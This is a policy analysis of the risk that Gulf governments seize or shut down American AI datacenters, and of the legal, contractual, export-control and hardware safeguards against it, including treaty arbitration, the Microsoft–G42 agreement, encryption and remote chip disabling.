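Law firms strongly recommend this kind of planning. White & Case's *Server wars* argues that investors can arrange treaty protection in almost any country, and that arbitration is often their only meaningful way to get paid after a political dispute. Quinn Emanuel warns that investors in AI datacenters study construction and chip supply more closely than the risk that governments will change the rules. Both firms would earn fees from the planning and from any arbitration, and White & Case ends *Server wars* by advertising its arbitration practice.

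Using a holding company to get treaty protection is probably worthwhile, at least for an owner. Suppose a site is worth $10 billion and the chance of seizure over twelve years is 3.5 percent, the average implied by Kobrin's count of past expropriations. If the treaty gives the owner an even chance of recovering the full value, the protection is worth about $175 million (0.035 × 0.5 × $10 billion), assuming that interest makes up for the delay. A holding company should cost far less than that, unless it creates a large tax bill.

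The firms have less reason to discuss how often investors lose. UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates* case list names seven known treaty claims against the country, none decided for the investor. Arbitrators dismissed two for lack of jurisdiction, the parties settled one, claimants dropped two, and the list gives no outcome for the other two. In the settled case, which has some bearing on datacenter staff, a Swedish investor had claimed $110.8 million after the UAE declined to renew his residence permit.

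One of the dismissed claims also supports the lawyers' advice. Hussein Soufraki sought $580 million over a cancelled port concession in Dubai, relying on his Italian nationality. The arbitrators found that he had lost that nationality years earlier. They added that an Italian company in his place would not have had this problem.

### What could a tenant claim?

The owner of the building and chips has the simplest claim, because both are clearly property. OpenAI may own neither the building nor the chips at Stargate UAE. Under the US–Bahrain treaty, leases, contractual rights and licences also count as investments, and many other bilateral investment treaties have similar lists.

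A lease may have little market value, though. If OpenAI pays the market price, another company would pay nothing to take over its lease. The lease becomes valuable when prices rise. If renting replacement chips cost 20 percent more than OpenAI's agreed rent for a full gigawatt, each remaining year of the lease would be worth about $4.8 billion at the prices in Carnegie's model. OpenAI could also claim any rent it had paid in advance.

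OpenAI would also have to show that the government, and not just G42, had caused the loss. The US–Bahrain treaty's full obligations apply to a state company only when it uses powers the government has delegated to it. If another treaty had a similar rule, OpenAI would need evidence that the state had directed G42.

Legal protection for a service contract is even more doubtful. Arbitrators often apply the Salini test, named after an Italian construction company's case against Morocco. They look for a commitment of money or other resources, a certain duration, risk, an expectation of profit, and a contribution to the host's economy. Newer treaties include some of these requirements. For example, the UAE's 2024 treaty with Bahrain requires a contribution of resources, risk, and an expectation of profit, according to HSF Kramer.

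*Subject-Matter Jurisdiction Issues in AI-Related Investment Treaty Cases* (Eftekhar, 2026) explains that building a datacenter would normally meet this test. A long-term contract to automate public services could also qualify. Selling subscriptions from abroad probably would not, because the company has put little into the host country. OpenAI's work for Abu Dhabi's government, which runs on machines inside the UAE, therefore has a better chance of protection than its sales of ChatGPT there.

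### Do model weights count as an investment?

Nobody knows yet whether investment treaties protect model weights, because arbitrators have not decided a case about them. Eftekhar discusses the closest equivalents, datasets and algorithms. Few legal systems treat either as property in its own right, but both can qualify as trade secrets if they are valuable and the owner takes reasonable care to keep them secret. Weights that a company has never published would seem to qualify too. The US–Bahrain treaty lists trade secrets as a form of investment.

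The host country's law decides whether the property right exists. A company whose weights were stolen in Abu Dhabi would need to show that Emirati law recognised them as a trade secret. It would also need to show that the weights were part of an investment in the UAE, since it had probably trained the model in the United States. Arbitrators usually look at an operation as a whole, so weights running in a datacenter the company had paid for would be easier to protect than weights on someone else's servers.

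According to *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026), no tribunal has definitively ruled on whether data can be an investment, and technology companies have brought few treaty claims of any kind. A pending case against Canada could clarify some of the law. The claimants sell seismic data to oil companies and accuse Canada of expropriating the data by disclosing it to others. Their claim is helped by a Canadian court's ruling that copyright protects the data. Nobody has such a ruling for model weights in the Gulf.

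Even a company that won this argument might struggle to show a loss, because after a theft it would still have its own copy of the model and could keep selling it. If the host used the stolen copy only in its ministries, the company might have lost no more than the fees those ministries would have paid. If the host gave the weights to a competitor, the loss could be very large, but the company would have to prove where the competitor got them.

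### War damage and requisition

Article 4 of the US–Bahrain treaty separates losses caused by war from losses caused by Bahrain's own forces. When war damages an American investment, Bahrain must treat the owner equally, which means it owes compensation only if it compensates Bahraini or other foreign companies in the same situation.

Leeds Beckett University concludes that this is Amazon's position after the Iranian strikes on its Bahrain datacenters. Amazon could try another rule in the treaty, which promises foreign investments "full protection and security". But arbitrators generally read such promises as a duty to take reasonable care, so Bahrain, as a small country, would have a good defence for failing to stop every Iranian drone.

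Bahrain would owe full compensation if its own forces requisitioned a datacenter, or if they destroyed one when the situation did not require it. For example, if the army took over Amazon's machines to run air-defence software, Bahrain would have to pay for them, even in wartime.

If the government switched off a datacenter during a war to save electricity for hospitals, it could argue that it had not taken the site and so owed Amazon only equal treatment. Amazon might reply that a long enough cut amounts to indirect expropriation. A host that wanted to pressure a tenant during a war would therefore have a stronger legal position if it cut the power and cited a shortage than if it sent soldiers to seize the site.

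Leeds Beckett University argues that Amazon has no treaty claim for the damage in the UAE, because the United States has no bilateral investment treaty with the country. That is correct if an American company holds the investment. If a Luxembourg subsidiary owns the Emirati site, Luxembourg's treaty with the UAE might apply instead.

### When the host pleads security

The US–Bahrain treaty also lets a government take any measure "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. According to the State Department's explanation of the treaty, each government judges for itself what is necessary, although the other expects it to act in good faith. A host could easily argue that a very large AI datacenter concerns its security, especially if its own ministries and armed forces use it.

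Other treaties have different wording, and arbitrators can reach different conclusions from the same facts. India cancelled a satellite contract with a company called Devas, partly because it wanted radio spectrum for its armed forces, and foreign investors brought two cases. One tribunal rejected India's security defence, while the other decided that security accounted for 60 percent of the cancellation and reduced the damages, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*.

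A recent case against Saudi Arabia suggests that a security defence has limits. When the kingdom cut ties with Qatar in 2017, a Qatari drug company lost its Saudi business. According to IISD's *Qatar Pharma and Al Sulaiti vs. Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the arbitrators accepted that they owed a high degree of deference to the kingdom's assessment of its security. But the company had asked for individual permission to keep supplying medical products, and Saudi Arabia had refused. Wolters Kluwer's *National Security is Not a Blank Cheque* interprets the case as giving deference to security policy in general but not to every restriction made under it.

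The company won nearly $100 million. A datacenter owner could use the same argument if a host had a genuine emergency but no good reason to shut that particular site. The owner would have a harder time than a seller of medicines, because AI chips are much easier to connect with national security.

### Collecting the money

Arbitrators usually award money rather than order the host to return the property, and the award takes a long time. Qatar Pharma lost its business in 2017 and received its final award on October 23, 2024 (Qatar Pharma, *Petition to Confirm Foreign Arbitral Award*, 2024). Saudi Arabia's challenge to the award was still before the English courts in September 2025 (Simson, *Saudi Blockade Leads To $100M Award To Qatar Pharma Co*, 2025). A datacenter owner would have replaced its chips twice in those eight years.

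If the host does not pay, the company can go to court in other countries. Members of ICSID must enforce its awards like judgments of their own courts. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to recognise other foreign awards, with few exceptions.

Even after a court recognises an award against a state, only some of the state's property can be seized to pay it. Most countries' laws protect embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves. Property that a state uses for business is easier to seize, but a separate state-owned company normally doesn't have to pay the state's debts.

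State funds and companies hold many of the Gulf's valuable foreign investments, so a creditor trying to collect from those assets might have to prove that MGX or Mubadala was not truly separate from the government. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, did this with Venezuela's state oil company. It won $1.2 billion from Venezuela in 2016 and two years later persuaded an American court to let it pursue shares the oil company held. The UAE would probably be a better debtor than Venezuela or Djibouti, because it has far more money and does far more business abroad.

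### Would an award deter the host?

Suppose again that a site is worth $10 billion. The host thinks the owner has an even chance of winning and collecting after eight years, with interest at 5 percent a year. To a government that values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the expected cost of the seizure is:

0.5 × $10 billion × 1.05⁸ × 0.9⁸ ≈ $3.2 billion

The host would get the site for about a third of its market price. If an award were certain, the cost would double to $6.4 billion. That is still less than the site is worth, because this impatient host discounts future payments faster than interest accrues. If the host had to pay in full promptly, it would make no profit.

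A compensation award would not necessarily stop a host that wanted compute for strategic reasons. Such a government might value the site at $15 billion because it could not buy as many chips at any price. Even if it paid the owner the full $10 billion on the day of the seizure, it would be $5 billion better off. In a war or a race for AI capability, it might consider the award a reasonable price.

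Refusing to pay an award could also raise the host's borrowing costs, and would give Washington a ruling to cite if it withheld chips in response. A host that had already decided to break with the United States might accept both consequences.

A treaty is most likely to deter a host that only wants money, because an arbitration award could take back its gains. The treaty would do little to stop that host from raising electricity prices or taxes instead.

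## Which safeguards do the United States and its companies ask for?

An arbitration award comes years after a seizure, so the United States and its companies also ask for safeguards that work sooner. American officials designed most of these to keep chips and models away from China. Some also restrain a host government, but none can force it to keep supplying electricity.

### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

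In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board. G42's past ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies worried US officials, so Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two firms, though the US and UAE governments had a say in the negotiations.

The text of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is not public, but *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pieced together the terms from company statements and press reports. G42 agreed to follow US export law, meet higher security standards and check customers' identities in order to exclude Chinese customers. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties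 and take the dispute to arbitration in London instead of an Emirati court.

G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and gave up its stakes in Chinese technology companies, which Chavez describes as voluntary steps outside the agreement. According to Lawfare, however, the stakes went to another investment vehicle controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42.

In September 2024 the US government approved chip exports to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. Microsoft runs its own cloud there, inside G42's building, under licence conditions that restrict who can use it. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", a separately locked area for the chips and model weights.

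The agreement seems to cover only the systems Microsoft runs. As of October 2025, Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE or the projects AWS and Nvidia had announced with Humain. The agreement would also offer little protection against the Emirati government, because G42 could deny responsibility for a power cut the government had ordered. It is better suited to a breach by G42 itself, such as renting chips to a Chinese customer.

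### Conditions on chip exports

An export licence can set conditions that the buyer must meet after the chips arrive. The licences that G42 and Humain received in November 2025 required security measures and regular reports, but the Commerce Department published few details. A month earlier, Chavez had expected Gulf licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, require logs of chip use, and give the United States the right to inspect the sites.

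Inspections and logs help Washington find out if a buyer has moved its chips or rented them to someone it shouldn't have, but they give Washington much less influence over how the buyer runs the site. Chavez points out that the main penalty, revoking a licence, comes after the damage is done and can be expensive and politically damaging.

He also worries about sites growing beyond what was approved. An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, expand the cooling and put up another building. Each change could comply with the rules, but after several of them the site would be much larger than the one US officials had assessed.

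The United States created a more standard process in 2024, when it opened its Validated End-User programme to datacenters. Operators that pass a security review and accept audits and reporting can import chips without a licence for each shipment. By October 2025 no operator in the Gulf appeared to have joined. Chavez suggests that governments preferred special deals for large projects, or that the requirements were too strict.

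Delivering chips in batches is also a safeguard, because a host that seizes one batch gives up the next. In Nvidia's deal with Humain, for example, the planned first delivery was 18,000 chips, and later deliveries need their own licences. Staged deals usually stop protecting the supplier at the end, when it has nothing left to withhold. This is less of a problem with AI chips because they need replacing.

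Suppose a site holds four batches of chips and each batch lasts four years. If all four arrive together, a host that seizes them immediately gets 4 × 4 = 16 batch-years of use. If the owner replaces one batch every year, the host gets at most 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, and the seizure also loses it a new delivery within a year.

### What lapsed for the UAE in July 2026

In July 2026 the Commerce Department exempted the Emirati government, G42 and eight American companies from chip licences, so future shipments to them no longer carried licence conditions. According to Just Security, the exemption removed the security conditions placed on earlier shipments and the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to datacenters in the UAE. The department's November rule restored some of the limits on remote access. The July rule does not mention chips that had already arrived under licence, so it is unclear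 whether the old conditions still apply to them.

Some controls remain besides the general restrictions on dangerous uses and users. According to Morgan Lewis, exporters break the law if they proceed with a sale knowing that it is highly likely to involve a violation. The United States also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to watch for smuggling.

The Commerce Department justified raising the UAE's export status partly by the country's commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. According to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, G42's subsidiary Core42 expects the change to improve security, and its head, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on it inaccurate. Core42 is one of the two Emirati companies that benefit most from the change.

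A better argument for the change is that it made the supply of chips more dependable. Disputes among US officials had held up licences for months. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, quotes a former Commerce Department official who thinks the new system leaves no room for such debates. This could make a seizure less likely, because a host that expects its next shipment to arrive on time has more to lose than one that doubts it will come.

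Just Security objects that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. It adds that the US government has less information about Emirati datacenters and less legal authority over them, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the international agreements on controlling sensitive goods.

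Critics also suspect a conflict of interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy. The purchase gives a future administration a reason to review the department's decision, though it does not prove that the department acted for the wrong reasons.

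For the risk of seizure or shutdown, the biggest loss is probably the information from reports and inspections. These would not have stopped the UAE from cutting the power, but they could have shown how many chips G42 was stockpiling, and therefore how long it could hold out if Washington stopped deliveries.

The law exempted the July rule from public comment, and the rule took effect on the day it was announced, so the department could restore the licences just as quickly. If G42 has to apply again in April 2027, the department will consider the company's compliance record and could ask for inspections in return for approval.

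### Gulf money and the ownership of G42

In 2025 Lawfare proposed that Gulf governments fund AI infrastructure in the United States on the same scale as American companies' AI investments in the Gulf. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the UAE had reaffirmed a similar commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, but gave no amount or deadline.

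Washington could freeze this money in a dispute. The money could also pay for datacenters that a developer could move its work to, although another company might already be using them. But Chavez warns that American companies that rely on Gulf money may move closer to Emirati and Saudi priorities to keep it.

Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, mostly owned by Americans. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Becoming an American company would spare G42 from reapplying for its chip exemption, but Morgan Lewis notes that the July rule does not define what it means to "become U.S. companies". It might mean moving the headquarters, selling more than half of the shares, or handing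 over control.

American investors could own 60 percent of G42 without controlling it if Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls it now, kept most of the votes. If Americans did gain control, US officials could supervise the company more closely, and its managers would have more reason to obey the US government. Renting chips to a banned customer would become riskier for those managers.

If Americans owned 51 percent of G42, the Emirati government would still control the land and the power, but more of what it could seize would belong to Americans. If G42 owned a $30 billion Stargate UAE site without debt, a seizure would cost the American owners about $15 billion, a loss that today would fall mainly on the Emirati side. Changing G42's ownership would therefore help prevent diversion to China but could make a seizure more tempting.

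### Data embassies

Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps backups of important government databases in a datacenter owned by the Luxembourg state. Luxembourg's officials cannot enter Estonia's part of the building without permission, and its courts cannot seize the equipment or the data. The two countries modeled these protections on the ones diplomatic law gives ordinary embassies.

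Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that puts foreign customers' data in its datacenters under the law of the customers' own countries. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment in April 2025, which proposes three arrangements:

- a private hub, which a foreign government uses for itself under an agreement with Saudi Arabia;
- an extended hub, which a company operates under a foreign country's law, again with an agreement between the two governments;
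- and a virtual hub, in which a provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state.

An American developer would probably use an extended hub, so it would need Washington to negotiate on its behalf. The UAE has also proposed data embassies, and its February 2025 AI agreement with France included "virtual data embassies" for both countries.

Gulf governments have a commercial reason to offer this. They want other countries to use their datacenters, and few foreign ministries would store sensitive records where the local police could read them. A host that broke its promise to one country would probably lose other countries' business.

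Estonia's agreement is a weak precedent for a frontier AI datacenter, though. Estonia stores backups in Luxembourg, so a power cut there would not stop the Estonian government from working, whereas OpenAI would run a commercial service at Stargate UAE and would lose revenue as soon as the machines stopped. Estonia and Luxembourg are also close allies in the European Union and NATO.

A data embassy mainly protects against searches, orders to hand over data and the seizure of equipment. Unless the agreement also covers electricity, the host's grid operator can cut the power without breaking any rule about entering the building. Even the ban on entry works only if the host honors it. In 1979 Iran's leaders supported the students who occupied the American embassy in Tehran, although a treaty required Iran to protect the embassy.

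### Encryption and protected processing

A developer can encrypt the model weights it stores in Abu Dhabi and keep the key in the United States, so that local employees have no key to hand over. When a server starts, it contacts a computer in the United States, proves that it is running approved software and receives the key. If the host seizes the building and the developer withholds the key, any server that restarts cannot decrypt the weights.

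The weights are more exposed while the model is running, because the chips have to decrypt them. Soldiers who took over the site without interrupting the power would find the key in the machines' memory. The developer could program its servers to erase the key after an hour without contact, but an ordinary cable fault could then take the whole site offline. A longer limit would keep the service running through more faults, but it would also give a thief more time before the key is erased.

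Protected processing reduces this exposure by keeping data in a sealed part of the chip, where even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains how Nvidia's H100 does this. Nvidia builds secret keys into each chip at the factory. The chip checks that its basic software has a valid signature, then produces a report that another computer can verify.

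Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware and rated how ready each one is. Cloud companies already use protected processing to separate customers who do not trust one another, but he concludes that using it to verify large AI workloads still needs research and development. On Nvidia's H100, protected processing did not work across multiple chips, which large models need. His evidence may be out of date for the Gulf, which is due to receive newer chips, and Nvidia had indicated that it would add support for multiple chips.

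A host government would also be harder to defend against than another cloud customer, because it would have physical access to the chips. Designers of protected processing generally do not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older form of protected processing for ordinary processors, and attackers can sometimes infer secrets by measuring how much power a chip uses.

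Even perfect encryption would protect only the developer's model and data. The host could erase the machines and run a downloaded model on them.

### Location checks

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing the chip's reply to a coded message. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A chip that replies within four milliseconds can therefore be at most 600 km away, since the message has to travel there and back. A server in Dubai could use this method to confirm that a chip was not in China, whose nearest border is more than 2,000 km away.

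Ansari rates the software version of this check as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no basic research. He cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the necessary locations for less than $1 million over several years. A version built into the hardware, which would be harder to fool, needs more development.

Location checks can detect smuggling but not seizure, because a seized datacenter stays where it is. Its chips would keep passing the checks unless the host disconnected them from the internet. The supplier would notice the disconnection, but it would probably already know about the seizure.

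### Remote disabling

Remote disabling would make seized chips useless. In the designs Ansari describes, a chip regularly needs a coded permission from outside. If the permission does not arrive, the chip stops or slows to about 1 percent of its normal performance. The host cannot avoid this by cutting the network, because that would also block the permission.

One design would put 10,000 locks on each chip, so that disabling just one would not be enough for an attacker. Each lock needs up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would need up to 400 million, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this estimate may be too optimistic, because locks that can resist physical attacks need extra circuits.

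A government with a specialised laboratory might still defeat the lock on an individual chip, but he considers it implausible that even a very capable state could do this to thousands of chips one at a time. States that help design or manufacture chips could plant a weakness in every chip, but the Gulf states do not make advanced chips.

He argues that locks need not be unbreakable if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, as with nuclear safeguards. This suits a treaty in which a country might cheat secretly, but it doesn't help after an open seizure, when the host is not trying to hide what it did. The lock would then have to keep the host out, though not forever. If the host needed a year to break it, the chips would lose about 40 percent of their value in that time, based on the earlier estimate of how quickly rental prices fall.

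These locks do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that they will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take another four years before enough chips have them. Counting from April 2026, the date of his paper, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. The chips now on their way to the Gulf would probably be due for replacement by then.

Host governments have a strong objection to remote disabling, which is that if the United States can disable seized chips, it can also disable chips that nobody has seized. Today Washington can refuse to send more chips, but the ones already in Abu Dhabi keep running. With remote disabling, it could shut down a hospital's AI system during a dispute about oil prices. The order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 would make a promise not to do this hard to believe. Ansari expects many states to find such power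 unacceptable, and he considers remote disabling speculative both for political reasons and because the technology isn't ready.

One proposal is to share the decision to disable a datacenter among several governments. If disabling it required the host's consent, the safeguard would be useless against a host that had seized the site. If Washington could do it alone, the objection would remain. Requiring the votes of perhaps three out of five countries would avoid both problems, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. The host would also have to trust countries that might themselves depend on American chips.

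### Keeping compute at home and spreading the rest

A developer can avoid giving a foreign host this leverage by building in the United States. Transformer, an AI news site, reported in late 2024 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed building datacenters with the UAE, then turned to American sites after officials in Washington raised concerns. But by May 2025 OpenAI had announced Stargate UAE.

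Much of the interest in building datacenters abroad comes from the shortage of American electricity. Transformer cited a forecast that AI datacenters worldwide would need another 130 GW by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only 30 GW. A developer that refused to build abroad might therefore have to wait for power.

A compromise is to keep the most sensitive work at home, such as training the newest models, and use foreign sites to run older ones. A host could then copy only the older weights. The developer loses some business, since customers near the foreign site would have to use the newest model from farther away or wait for it.

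Under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, large American cloud companies that wanted general permission to export chips would have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. They could have put no more than a quarter outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were outside the group, so a company that wanted 1 GW in Abu Dhabi would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide (1 ÷ 0.07).

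After the Trump administration dropped the rule, it at first planned to replace it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to do so, according to Morgan Lewis. Developers can still set such a limit for themselves, but competition makes that harder because a rival may take a Gulf site that they turn down.

Spreading foreign sites over several countries reduces the harm that any one host can do. Harm rises faster than the share of compute lost. If it grows with the square of that share, losing 20 percent of compute at once does 16 times as much harm as losing 5 percent. Splitting that 20 percent evenly among four hosts, each as likely to cause a shutdown as a single host would be, makes a shutdown about four times as likely but cuts the expected harm to a quarter.

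Spreading datacenters across several countries works best if the hosts are unlikely to act together or be attacked together. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar in 2017, and Iran struck datacenters in the UAE and Bahrain this year. A developer with sites in the UAE, Norway and India would be better protected than one with the same capacity in three Gulf states. But spreading out also puts copies of the developer's model in more places, which gives thieves more chances to steal it.

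### Which safeguard works against which action?

In the table, "prevents" means the safeguard makes the action technically very difficult, "deters" means the host would lose more by acting or be more likely to be discovered, and "limits the loss" means the host can still act but does less harm. The entries are rough judgements of what each safeguard does if it works as intended.

| Safeguard | Status in December 2026 | Cutting power or network | Copying data or weights | Using seized chips | Moving chips or renting them to banned users |
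|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Signed in 2024; covers Microsoft-run systems | Little effect | Deters | Little effect | Deters |
| Licence conditions | In force for Saudi Arabia; lapsed for approved UAE buyers | Little effect | Deters | Little effect | Deters |
| Delivery in batches | In use, but the UAE can now stockpile | Deters | Deters | Deters | Deters |
| Matching investment | Promised by the UAE | Deters | Deters | Deters | Little effect |
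| American ownership of G42 | Reportedly promised | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Deters |
| Data embassy | Draft law in Saudi Arabia; proposed by the UAE | Little effect | Deters | Deters | Little effect |
| Encryption with keys abroad | Available | No effect | Prevents for stored data | No effect | No effect |
| Protected processing | Available in part | No effect | Prevents simpler attacks | No effect | No effect |
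| Location checks | Near-term | No effect | No effect | No effect | Deters moving chips |
| Remote disabling | Needs years of development | No effect | No effect | Prevents | Prevents |
| Keeping sensitive work at home | Company's choice | Limits the loss | Prevents for that work | Limits the loss | No effect |
| Cap on compute per country | Official limit dropped in 2025 | Limits the loss | Little effect | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
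| Several host countries | Company's choice | Limits the loss | Little effect | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |

None of the safeguards in the table prevents a host from cutting the power. Technical locks withhold something the host needs, such as a key or a permission, so they can stop the host from using a seized site. But a datacenter also needs electricity, which the host controls.

Locks therefore help most against a government that wants the chips or the model for itself, and do little against one that wants concessions, since it doesn't need to run the machines. In the earlier formula, the payment depends on how much the developer and the host would each lose in a shutdown, and a lock changes neither loss. The developer can reduce its own loss by keeping capacity elsewhere, and the American side can raise the host's by making future chips and investments depend on good relations.

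These safeguards also offer little protection against higher electricity prices or taxes. A developer could ask for a long-term contract that fixes its power price, but it would still be exposed to a new tax.

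## Could a host win a lasting share of AI's gains?

A Gulf government could probably charge American developers more while they needed its sites, but keeping a share of AI's gains after that would be much harder. No host is known to have tried, so the answer depends mostly on theory and a few recent deals.

Soliman (2026) explains in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that Gulf governments expect oil to bring them less income and influence, and hope that compute will make up for the loss. But a country that hosts foreign datacenters may own little more than the land and the power lines, whereas an oil exporter owns its oil.

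### Why a promise to share later is hard to believe

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, where a deal can fail because one side will have a reason to break it later and nobody can force it to comply.

Suppose one state is weak today but will soon be strong. To avoid an attack now, it would promise to make only modest demands later. But both sides know it will ask for more once it can, so the other state may attack while it still has the advantage. According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept". This can happen even if both sides understand each other's strength and motives perfectly.

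Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out the most that the rising side can credibly promise. It can give up everything there is to share this year. From next year on, it can promise only the remainder after keeping as much as it could get by breaking the deal, because nobody would expect it to settle for less than that.

In an example with invented figures, a host and an American developer share gains of $10 billion a year, starting now. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today (δ = 0.9), the gains are worth $100 billion in total. The host could get $30 billion by seizing the site now. Next year, the remaining gains will again be worth $100 billion, but the developer will be able to get $90 billion without the host. The most the developer can promise the host is therefore all of this year's $10 billion plus $10 billion next year, which is worth $9 billion today. That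 total of $19 billion is less than $30 billion, so the host does better by seizing the site.

If the developer could get only $70 billion on its own next year, it could promise $37 billion (10 + 0.9 × 30), and the deal would hold. In Powell's model, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides save by cooperating, so slower shifts leave room for a deal.

Fearon also discusses concessions that make the next demand harder to resist. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A developer would have a similar reason to refuse to give a host a copy of its model weights. Paying higher rent would be less dangerous because it would do little to strengthen the host in the next dispute.

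### If the benefits will last only three more years

In the earlier example of a possible seizure, the host expected $2 billion a year from good relations for ever. With a δ of 0.9, this was worth $18 billion, so the host passed up a seizure worth $10 billion. Now suppose the host learns that the developer will need it for only three more years. The future benefits are then worth:

2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.729 ≈ $4.9 billion

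Seizure is now worth about twice as much to the host as good relations, even though the host is as patient as before. To prevent a seizure, the benefits of good relations would have to last at least eight years, or rise to about $4.1 billion a year for the three years that remain.

The host also has a reason to seize the site quickly. If the site's value falls as its chips age, it will be worth only about $6 billion in a year. Seizing it now would bring the host $10 billion, while waiting a year would bring $2 billion in benefits and a $6 billion site, together worth $7.2 billion today.

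A real host would not know the date so exactly, but it might see signs that its time was running out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market listing filing as saying that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI. If that works, the leading developers could quickly extend their lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state that is about to develop superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. A host could take the less drastic step of sending police to the site.

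The host's position in the Gulf, however, is still improving. Most of the Abu Dhabi campus is unbuilt, so a government that wanted to seize compute would get far more by waiting. A seizure would be most tempting if the campus were full of new chips and the United States seemed about to stop needing it. This is an inference from the models, and nothing suggests that the UAE is planning a seizure.

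The American side could make seizing the site less tempting by giving the host a lasting benefit. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. In the three-year example, a claim worth a little over $5 billion would be enough, provided the host would lose it by seizing the site.

### Shares in AI developers

Shares in an AI developer are the most obvious lasting claim, because their value can grow with the company long after a particular datacenter is obsolete. Gulf investors already own shares in several leading developers. The table combines details from Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

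| Investor | Company | Known investment |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round, joined a $65 billion round, and bought more when the company went public |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | xAI | Invested $3 billion, since converted into shares of SpaceX, which merged with xAI |
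| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI and Anthropic | Invested in xAI in 2024 and joined Anthropic's $65 billion round |
| Kingdom Holding, Saudi Arabia, and the Oman Investment Authority | xAI | Invested in 2024 |
| International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, UAE | SpaceX | Invested in 2022, before the merger with xAI |

None of these investors has disclosed what percentage it owns, but MGX's stake in Anthropic can be roughly estimated. Varghese reports that MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, November 19, 2026. The Associated Press put the company's value at that time at roughly $1.75 trillion. A stake is worth at least as much as the gain on it, so MGX owned at least about 1.1 percent of Anthropic.

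Not all of that gain belongs to Abu Dhabi. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that MGX raised money for its AI fund from outside investors, who will receive a share of any profit.

These stakes are weak evidence that custody can win shares, because the investors paid for them. Anthropic is not among the American companies approved to receive chips in the UAE without individual licences, and it has no known role in the Abu Dhabi campus. Singapore's state investors, GIC and Temasek, also bought into Anthropic. GIC (2026) says it co-led the $65 billion round and lists Temasek and MGX among its significant investors.

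OpenAI's latest fundraising suggests that the UAE gets no special price. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, reported that Emirati funds might together invest up to $10 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI was also telling the American investment firm BlackRock that this valuation was fixed. The talks were unsettled, but at that valuation $10 billion would buy about 0.7 percent of the company.

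The closest link between hosting and ownership is in Saudi Arabia, where Humain plans a datacenter with xAI and has also invested in the company. One deal may have helped the other, but Humain paid $3 billion for its stake, and there is no public evidence that it got a discount.

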